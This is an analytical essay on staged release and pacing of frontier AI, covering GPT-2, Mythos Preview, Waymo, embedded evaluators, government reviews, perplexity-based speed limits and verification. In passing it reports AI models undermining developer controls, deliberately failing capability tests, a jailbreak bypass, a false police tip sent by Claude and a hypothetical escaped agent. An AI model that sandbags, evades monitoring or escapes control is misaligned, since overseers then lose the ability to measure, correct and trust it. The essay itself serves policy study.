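OpenAI's release of GPT-2 in 2019 is the best-known early example of staging. The company published a version with 124 million parameters in February, one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. Between releases, it looked for misuse and let university researchers study the larger versions. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman and colleagues, 2019) is OpenAI's account of the process. By November, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and researchers at Cornell had found that people rated the full model's writing only slightly more credible than the 774-million version's (6.91 against 6.72 out of 10).

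But only the size of the model changed between stages. Anyone could download each version on the day it came out. If serious misuse had appeared in June, OpenAI could have held back the larger models but could not have recalled the two it had published. A small model's record was also limited evidence about a larger one, which might be able to do things the small one couldn't. OpenAI also lost control of the timetable in August, when two recent Brown University graduates published their own copy of the full-sized model, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

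Publishing a model's weights gives every later group permanent access at once, so the developer can no longer pause the release or withdraw the model. A developer that wants to publish weights should therefore first take the model through all five stages on its own computers, and treat publication as a separate, final decision. Even a perfect record in those stages wouldn't be enough to justify publication, because that record depends partly on filters and monitoring that a downloaded copy doesn't have. The developer has to work out what people could do with the model after removing every safeguard.

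### Mythos and the missing stage

Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview in April 2026 comes close to the first three stages. *Project Glasswing* names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. The partners' job was to fix software flaws, thousands of which the model had already found, and not to test whether the model was harmless.

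Anthropic also published a 244-page description of the model. It had never done this for a model it wasn't selling, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. Publishing the evidence at this stage is good practice because outsiders can object before the next stage begins.

A summary of that document, also called *Project Glasswing*, describes classifiers that monitored the partners for misuse but did not block anything. A filter that blocked hacking would have stopped the defenders from doing their work. Two months with these partners therefore provided almost no evidence about the filters the public version would depend on.

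Anthropic then skipped the fourth stage and released Fable 5 to everyone on 9 June. Within three days, a bypass had led the government to intervene. Releasing the model to 1 per cent of users for a week first might not have revealed that bypass, since skilled attackers are rare. But if the order had come during that week, the shutdown would have interrupted far fewer people, and most of them could have gone back to their previous model.

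### Waymo's freeways

Waymo, the driverless car company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has released its service in stages for years. In a new area, it usually carries its own employees first and the public later. It treated freeways as a separate step. Employees began riding on them without a human driver in early 2024, and the public began in November 2025.

Waymo's overall record is strong. The company analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026). The analysis is Waymo's own, but it covers far more than the few million miles that Kalra and Paddock thought could be enough to compare injuries.

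On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. Several had entered a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but kept giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

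This is roughly how withdrawal ought to work. The state acted on a near miss, before anyone was injured, and didn't need the company's consent. It removed the cars from one kind of road without shutting down a service that was probably preventing injuries elsewhere. AI developers could similarly stop a model from acting on live websites while still letting it answer questions. They would find near misses harder to spot, though, than a car in a closed lane where police are standing.

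The episode also shows that a good average record can be a poor guide to unusual conditions. Millions of uneventful miles on ordinary roads are weak evidence of how a car will handle a construction closure, as are months of ordinary conversations of how an AI agent will behave when it works alone for days.

### A fortnight's wait and a hold on releases

On 30 November Amodei announced that, as an experiment, Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, the work of making later models more powerful. This is the closest step yet to the first gate in the table. It keeps a new model away from the work in which hidden faults could do the most lasting damage, while staff can learn about it from other tasks. The most serious incidents with Mythos Preview emerged over several weeks of internal use, so 14 days would probably have revealed only some of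 them. It would be better to end the wait after staff have watched a set number of long working sessions, since the company would learn very little from 14 days in which hardly anyone used the model.

Anthropic is holding back general releases until its filters against misuse improve. The delay falls between release to vetted users and release to the public, which is where the June bypass suggested it was needed. A hold works best if the developer announces beforehand which result will end it, such as experts attacking the filters for a set number of hours without finding a universal jailbreak. Otherwise, the developer can lower the standard during the hold under pressure to launch.

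### Who signs off?

At nearly every stage, the developer decides for itself whether to continue. Governments have begun to test models before release, but most of their arrangements are voluntary.

The main American testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. On 5 May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that it had renegotiated its older ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. The new agreements let CAISI test models before and after release, including in classified settings. Developers may provide versions with some or all safeguards removed, so officials can measure capabilities that the safeguards would otherwise hide. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for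 AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. But its findings are meant to prompt voluntary improvements, and the agreements give it no power to block a release. Its independence is also uncertain, since a previous director was reportedly pushed out after four days.

In June President Trump ordered officials to write a framework for reviewing frontier models, and on 4 August the White House discussed it with the leading companies. Developers may submit a model for review for up to 30 days before release. Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the government planned to keep the framework's details secret, and quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objecting to "secret, voluntary rules". Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a model passed or what passing means.

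As far as Nolan could learn, the framework would limit employees' access to a model during the review. This improves on most earlier proposals, which ignored internal use. But officials reportedly told companies to submit models nearly ready for launch, and by then staff may have been using them for months. The framework also seems to leave out open-weight models, for which a review before release matters most.

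The government can stop a model, as it did in June when it placed Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls. But it has no published standard for when to use that power, so developers can't plan for its use and the public can't judge whether officials used it well.

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is voluntary too, although companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A developer that signs the safety chapter must assess severe risks before it puts a model on the European market, and must send a report to the EU's AI Office. It may go ahead only if the risks are acceptable, but it writes the criteria and makes the judgement itself. The code also calls for lighter checks during development, independent outside evaluators in most cases, and reports of serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

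California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is binding. Large frontier developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They must also send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. The law defines critical incidents narrowly, so the false tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police probably wouldn't count. Like the European code, SB 53 doesn't require developers to get anyone's approval before a release.

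### Evaluators inside the building

An outside tester who receives a finished model for a few days can't judge how the company used it during the previous months. Embedded evaluators are supposed to make that possible. Amodei committed Anthropic to them in September, comparing them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its models and how it trains them.

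Six people from METR began this work at Anthropic in October, using company desks, equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto their conclusions, as Boero (2026) explains in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* ("Six independent evaluators move into Anthropic"). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets conditions for independence, including that evaluators should hold no equity in the company. SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture are also working as evaluators, and Anthropic has begun talks with others, including Hugging Face.

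OpenAI followed on 16 November with four pilot projects, which *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes:

- Apollo Research is to find out whether models try to undermine OpenAI's controls, and whether anyone would notice. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) gives it six people for four months.
- METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results.
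- Transluce, another research group, is to review OpenAI's own alignment tests. Its announcement, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, puts the length at six weeks.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, is to help monitor and correct training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

Sam Altman had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but agrees that the terms fall short of the promise. He quotes Apollo's conditions for publishing, which let OpenAI ask for redactions of confidential material, but not simply because a finding is unflattering. Apollo can't publish what employees say in conversation unless OpenAI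 formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

That last right is valuable because readers will at least know where the gaps are. The short duration is a bigger problem for staged testing, since a six-week project may end before the next model enters internal use, when an embedded evaluator would be most useful. METR (2026) favours repeated assessments of a whole company over a single check at each public release. This fits the procedure better because the first gate applies again to every new model.

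Evaluators need more than access. Irene Solaiman, who led OpenAI's report on the GPT-2 release and is now head of policy at Hugging Face, stresses expertise and tests that others can repeat. Evaluators can publish a warning, and a company that fears bad publicity may act on it, but none of the announced arrangements lets them keep a model from moving to its next stage.

### METR's verdict on Anthropic

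METR's reviews of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* give some idea of what such evaluators can contribute. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines Anthropic's claim that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophe as of July. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal version of the report, under older terms that let Anthropic veto the review. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

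Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of its safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

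A safety argument that rests on a model's weakness may justify letting the July models through a gate, but it can't be reused for stronger successors. Anthropic has already seen how quickly the situation can change. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November after a much deeper look at the company's data, agreed that the July models posed a low risk. It also found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that automates research.

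The reviews came too late to help decide whether a stage of testing should go ahead. The first appeared 14 weeks after 15 July, the date of the models that METR assessed. For a review to determine whether a stage goes ahead, the evaluator would have to give at least a preliminary judgement before that stage begins.

Competition also limits what the public learns from independent assessments. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other developers. This worry is legitimate, since publishing ways to speed up AI research would make the race worse. METR could still state its main conclusions freely and list what it had to leave out. But readers have to trust its judgement on the points that matter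 most, which makes its independence from Anthropic more important.

### What the procedure costs

Many of the safeguards add almost no time to the schedule, because staff can work on them while training and testing continue. Examples are testing the containment by attacking it, writing the stopping rules, building a switch for each group of users, replaying old conversations and giving evaluators a desk. This work requires money, computing power and skilled people. Anthropic moved more than 100 staff to safety work in November, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). A large company can spare that many people more easily than a small one can.

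Delay is the larger burden. A 14-day wait before research use, a 30-day government review and 16 weekly doublings would take 156 days, or about 22 weeks, if done in sequence. Replacing the doublings with five weekly tenfold steps would cut the total to 79 days. If the government reviewed the model while vetted users were working with it, the shorter schedule could take as little as seven weeks. Anthropic took 15 weeks to go from the first internal use of Mythos Preview to the general release of Fable 5. The leading American companies are only a few months apart, so the slowest schedule could erase a company's whole lead, while the fastest would erase only part of it. Trials that have to follow people for months, such as laboratory studies of whether AI helps people make biological weapons, would take longer than any of these schedules.

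A developer that delays a public release mainly loses customers and revenue, because it can keep building its next model in the meantime. Investors don't always mind a delay. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose on the news of its hold. However, one day's trading is weak evidence about the long-term cost.

Restricting a model's use in research slows technical progress, but by less than the length of the restriction. Suppose a new model would let a company do research 1.5 times as fast. During a 14-day wait, the staff still do 14 days of work at the old speed. That work would have taken 9.3 days (14/1.5) with the new model, so the wait sets them back 4.7 days. If the new model would double their speed, the wait sets them back seven days. A company that waits alone falls behind its rivals by this much with every new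 model, but if all of them waited, none would fall behind the others.

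## Can developers slow down, alone or together?

A company loses much less by waiting if its rivals wait too. Still, most slowdowns so far have come from companies acting alone, because a company can delay its own work without anyone else's consent.

### One company alone

According to its *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic finished training the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. That November, OpenAI launched ChatGPT, which became the first famous product of the chatbot boom. Anthropic released Claude the following March, when the gap between its model and the best public ones had narrowed. Holding Claude back may have delayed the boom by a few months, but it could not prevent it.

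The latest delay is to *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights against theft. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no incident prompted the decision. He calls six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

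Anthropic kept selling its existing models and continued smaller-scale research during the delay, Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Amodei expects that research to make up some of the lost time, but far from all of it. Anthropic also limited internal use of one frontier model until it had done more testing. If it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, it will extend the delay.

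A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and needed its computers for the later stages of training anyway. In that case the delay would have been a small sacrifice. Another commenter replied that faking such a public commitment would be egregious and that somebody would blow the whistle. Outsiders can't tell from the announcement whether the first commenter was right, but METR's staff inside the company may be able to.

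### How six weeks can become two or three days

Lifland estimates that the pretraining delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The figure comes from the AI Futures Project's computer model of how AI research speeds up as AI systems do more of it. The model gives a wide range of possible dates, and Lifland thinks it slightly underestimates the delay's effect.

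The effect is small mainly because research doesn't stop. During the six weeks, Anthropic's staff can still run experiments and find better training methods, and the model they start in January can use whatever they have found. A loss of 2.5 days in 42 is what we would get if research had run

2.5 / 42 ≈ 6 per cent

slower throughout the delay.

Rivals further limit the benefit of a delay. Suppose one company would reach a dangerous capability on 1 March and its nearest competitor on 20 March. If the first company stops completely for six weeks, the capability arrives only 19 days later than it would have. The company's product is still six weeks late, and it may lose customers as a result.

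Anthropic's experimental 14-day wait before it uses a new model for capabilities research could do more, because it would apply to one model after another. Lifland expects that keeping up the wait throughout the period of rapid automation would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that this would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months, under the generous assumption that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

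Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same model to estimate the effect on superintelligence. A 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days and a 60-day wait by only about four months, because research would continue with the previous model. In his September essay, Amodei hoped pacing might provide "even an extra year or two", but the estimated delay from his waiting period is far shorter. The two sets of estimates agree partly because they come from the same model, so they don't confirm each other.

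One developer's restraint looks much more useful in Gan's model, but mainly because the model counts each developer as a separate source of danger. A company that stops a risky project removes the risk of that project going wrong, but it can't by itself delay the date when somebody has such a system.

### What the employees asked for

The July statement *Pacing the Frontier* asks for "the technical and governance tools needed" for developers to slow down together if it becomes necessary. It does not ask anyone to slow down immediately. Mowshowitz reproduces the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* and counts 1,224 signatures soon after publication.

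Senior people who disagree about how dangerous AI is signed this modest request. They included Amodei and Kaplan of Anthropic, Pachocki of OpenAI and Meta's chief scientist. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the statement as companies, but Musk's AI company was absent. One count on 28 July found that only 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's had signed, based on LinkedIn's figures for the size of each company.

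Nate Soares thought the statement played down the danger. It began by saying that AI could help create a much better future but that this was "not guaranteed". He compared this to engineers announcing that a bridge could greatly improve commuting while they disagree about whether its chance of collapsing is small or very large. He also doubted that security measures or oversight would help against machines that had begun to improve themselves. Critics on the opposite side said that preparing any international agreement was a step towards tyranny, or that the companies were really protecting their profits.

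Mowshowitz agrees with much of Soares's criticism but defends the vague wording, because a blunter text would have had fewer signatures. This seems right for a statement whose main effect was to show how many insiders were worried. But a signature doesn't show what the person would accept in practice, since someone who wants a pause next month and someone who thinks a pause will never be necessary could both sign.

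### Why companies can't just make a deal

Geoff Penington, a signatory from OpenAI, said that a coordinated slowdown would raise many problems, including antitrust. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually rule that a deal between competitors to limit what they produce is illegal, without considering whether it had benefits.

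Safety is a weak defence against an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that such competition would lead to cheap and dangerous structures. The Supreme Court rejected this, holding that a defendant can't justify an agreement by claiming that competition itself is harmful. AI companies that agreed to delay their models because racing is dangerous would be making a similar claim.

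Competition law does leave developers some options. Courts are more lenient about shared technical standards, weighing their benefits against their effect on competition. Companies may also lobby the government together, as the July signatories did, and each may decide for itself to slow down. But independent promises are weak because nobody can enforce them, and they look more like an agreement as companies tie them more firmly together. Congress could solve this problem by requiring a slowdown or by exempting it from competition law.

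Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September. The accord has the government's support but is not legally binding, so a company that ignored it would risk embarrassment but no legal penalty. It does not limit how fast companies develop AI. According to Amodei, it recommends steps across the industry similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators. Altman has pointed out that the signatories also agreed to establish standards and best practices for safety. So far the accord has mainly been a starting point for arguments about what those standards should be.

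### A speed limit measured in perplexity

OpenAI made the most concrete suggestion. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that developers measure their progress by *perplexity*, which shows how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. The model reads the text in pieces called tokens, and before each one it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If it gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, its loss is

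−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

and its perplexity is e raised to that power. Lower is better. On a collection of OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* ("OpenAI wants to measure the pace of AI by perplexity"). With natural logarithms, this means that it typically gave the right token a probability of e^−0.99, or 37 per cent.

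Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, where the typical probability is about 50 per cent, but he can't say what they will be. He wants developers to agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross the first limit until they have reached a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One example he gives is finding a replacement for reading models' written reasoning. Altman and Brockman take up the same idea in their proposal of 30 November.

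Different companies' scores aren't directly comparable. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 100. If one divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.77, so the second looks far more advanced. An outside body could fix this by testing every model on the same texts and dividing the total loss by the number of letters instead of tokens.

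Kaplan (2026) raises more serious objections. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* welcomes the proposal and publishes Anthropic's own figures, but argues that perplexity does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later training stage in which models learn to solve problems and write software. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) ("Anthropic responds to the idea of an AI speed limit") gives his examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 had almost the same loss, yet they scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

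OpenAI's history supports him. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the models became far more capable. Loss has been falling quickly again since GPT-5.3, so a limit would restrict OpenAI more now than it would have during that period.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress would continue under a limit. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, ability grew 52 per cent as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier (margin of error 35 to 75 per cent). If closed models behave the same way, a limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov warns that closed models may behave differently, especially once companies have no other way to improve them.

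Kaplan also argues that a company could evade the limit with little sacrifice, by changing its training so that the model's score gets worse but its abilities don't. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an absurd example. A model that assigns zero probability to the letter Z has infinite perplexity on any text that contains one, however capable it is. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might struggle to judge whether a subtler change was cheating.

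His third worry is that limiting another kind of training could lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of environments for reinforcement learning, and has evidence that flawed environments contributed to recent incidents.

Larsen and colleagues add that unused progress would accumulate. If researchers keep finding better methods that they aren't yet allowed to use in a large run, somebody could steal those methods, or a company could apply them all at once when the limit rises. The next model would then be a big jump, which gradual release is supposed to avoid. Larsen and colleagues would still adopt the limit, because even a temporary delay gives more time and developers can improve a standard once they have one.

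Kaplan would also measure the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures are closer to what people fear, but they depend on tests that a capable model may recognise and deliberately fail. Perplexity is easier to calculate but harder to connect with any particular danger. Using several measures would make evasion harder, provided someone other than the developer takes them. Pachocki did not say who that should be.

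### What Congress could require

Amodei wants legislation based on risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and pacing of frontier AI development. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei would let states pass stricter laws in most areas. He would also let the government use a defined procedure to block a model's training or internal use as well as its release.

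By 4 December members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, which Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ in how a model reaches the public and in whether the government could limit speed:

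- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would let the government stop a dangerous model but sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. It would also put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm other people.

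None of these proposals is law. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would start in July 2028, and AI may be doing most AI research by then. Any bill this Congress does not pass before it ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

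A requirement for approval before release would also come late for a model that its developer has been using internally for months. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes rules that would apply earlier. The simplest would require companies to use all their computing power to serve customers, which would stop them from training new frontier models while the rule lasted. A milder version would reserve 70 per cent for customers and 25 per cent for safety research, leaving 5 per cent for making models more capable. Companies would have to publish nearly all the work done with the safety share. They would then have little reason to disguise capabilities research as safety research, because they would be paying for results that their competitors got free.

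Another option is to let companies use a model for AI research only once it is at least nine months old. The public would then usually get a new model before its developer could use it to build the next one.

The AI Futures Project also considers a limit on risk itself, such as a 1 per cent chance of existential catastrophe per company per month. That sounds strict, but over 17 months three companies would together run a risk of

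1 − 0.99^51 ≈ 40 per cent.

The number comes from an invented example, in which risk assessors estimate that a full-speed race would carry a 75 per cent risk and that the United States could reduce that risk to around 40 per cent while staying ahead of China. The AI Futures Project is highly uncertain about the real figures, but the example shows how much danger a government might accept if it treated keeping its lead as a fixed requirement and adjusted safety to fit.

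A limit on risk also requires someone to measure that risk. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues against rules that require a developer to convince auditors that each model is safe. He compares them to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may work less well than expected. Since nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case that a dangerously capable model is safe, he expects companies to carry on with "a stamp of approval". His criticism is persuasive for the next few years, because an auditor can count the chips serving customers more reliably than anyone can estimate a monthly chance of extinction.

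### Washington and Beijing

American law can't slow Chinese developers directly, though American restraint would leave them with less to copy. After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Such a channel could matter if an escaped AI agent attacked a foreign network and the victim mistook the attack for an act of war.

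Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement from the talks mentioned this agreement.

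None of these commitments limits what either country may train, use or release. They are useful mainly because they give officials a reason to keep meeting. To test whether the other country would slow down, a government would need a specific proposal and a way to check compliance.

### What inspectors would have to see

Chips are the easiest thing to watch. Only a few companies can make the most advanced ones, and large data centres use so much electricity that they are hard to hide. Inspectors could compare sales records with what they find in declared buildings. Smuggled chips would be missing from the records. This is one argument for the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require a way to check the location of exported chips. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says it is one of three chip bills that Amodei supports.

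Counting chips doesn't reveal what they are doing, so inspectors would also have to detect large training runs. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. A run of 10^26 operations then takes

10^26 / (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds,

or about 2.9 million chip-days. Finishing in 100 days would require about 29,000 chips, which would be difficult to conceal. But training methods keep improving. If they became four times as efficient each year, the same model would need about 7,200 chips a year later and 1,800 the year after that. An agreement that limited only the size of training runs would therefore have to keep lowering the limit, or restrict research on better methods too.

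Internal use is the hardest to verify. From outside, a chip that answers a customer's question looks the same as one that runs an agent doing AI research. The AI Futures Project proposes giving auditors the same access as privileged employees, so that they could see which models the company was using and for what. The auditors would have to decide which tasks counted as AI research, and stop the company from getting round the limit by paying an outside firm to generate training data or by learning from its customers' conversations. Interviews with employees and protection for whistleblowers would help.

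Inspection of this kind seems feasible within one country, since Anthropic already has outsiders working in its offices. It is much harder between rivals, because inspectors who can read a company's research logs can also learn its secrets. Governments might start by inspecting chips and large training runs, and accept that small secret projects would escape notice. The danger from those projects would depend on how much computing power they needed.

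### Slow down, pause or keep going?

People who oppose slowing down have a good reason to fear a lost lead. A democracy's slowdown would be public, while China's might be impossible to confirm, and a lead might not be recoverable if AI had begun to speed up its own development. But a delay can also protect a lead. Suppose a company is 180 days ahead and has a 50 per cent chance of losing everything to theft. Its expected lead is 90 days. A six-week delay that reduced the chance of theft to 20 per cent would leave it with

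0.8 × 138 ≈ 110 days.

These numbers are invented, but the security of its weights was one of the two main reasons Anthropic gave for its delay.

Others fear that limits would entrench the leading companies. A small developer can't spare 100 people for safety work, and a rule that stops frontier models from advancing would also keep the companies building them in their current order. A regulator with wide discretion could favour its friends. The AI Futures Project accepts that rules based on judgements about safety are more open to abuse than a limit on computing power that applies equally to all frontier companies. These concerns are good reasons to write simple rules and exempt small developers, but they are a weaker case for having no rules, since the government has already shown that it can order a model off the market without any published standard.

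Amodei wants to slow down without stopping. He considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and AI could bring great benefits in medicine and elsewhere. He also thinks companies can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it concluded otherwise. The best argument for his position is that it doesn't depend on China. The United States can require waiting periods and inspections now, and tighter chip controls could give it more time.

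He hopes for an extra year or two, but estimates that the American lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Unless China slows down too, his plan depends on chip controls and better security widening the lead to the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic considers possible.

The AI Futures Project thinks even that would be too short. In July, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), it proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 while spreading power over AI across more companies and countries. Lifland argues that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, longer than any American lead could last, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. The early pause he proposes would allow time to negotiate one and show that the United States was serious. If the talks failed, American companies would go only as fast as necessary to stay ahead.

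Much of this disagreement is about how long it will take to learn to control very capable AI. If a year of extra work is enough, Amodei's plan could succeed without China's help, and a pause would risk the lead for little gain. If it takes ten years, his plan would use up the whole lead and still end with a system nobody knows how to control.
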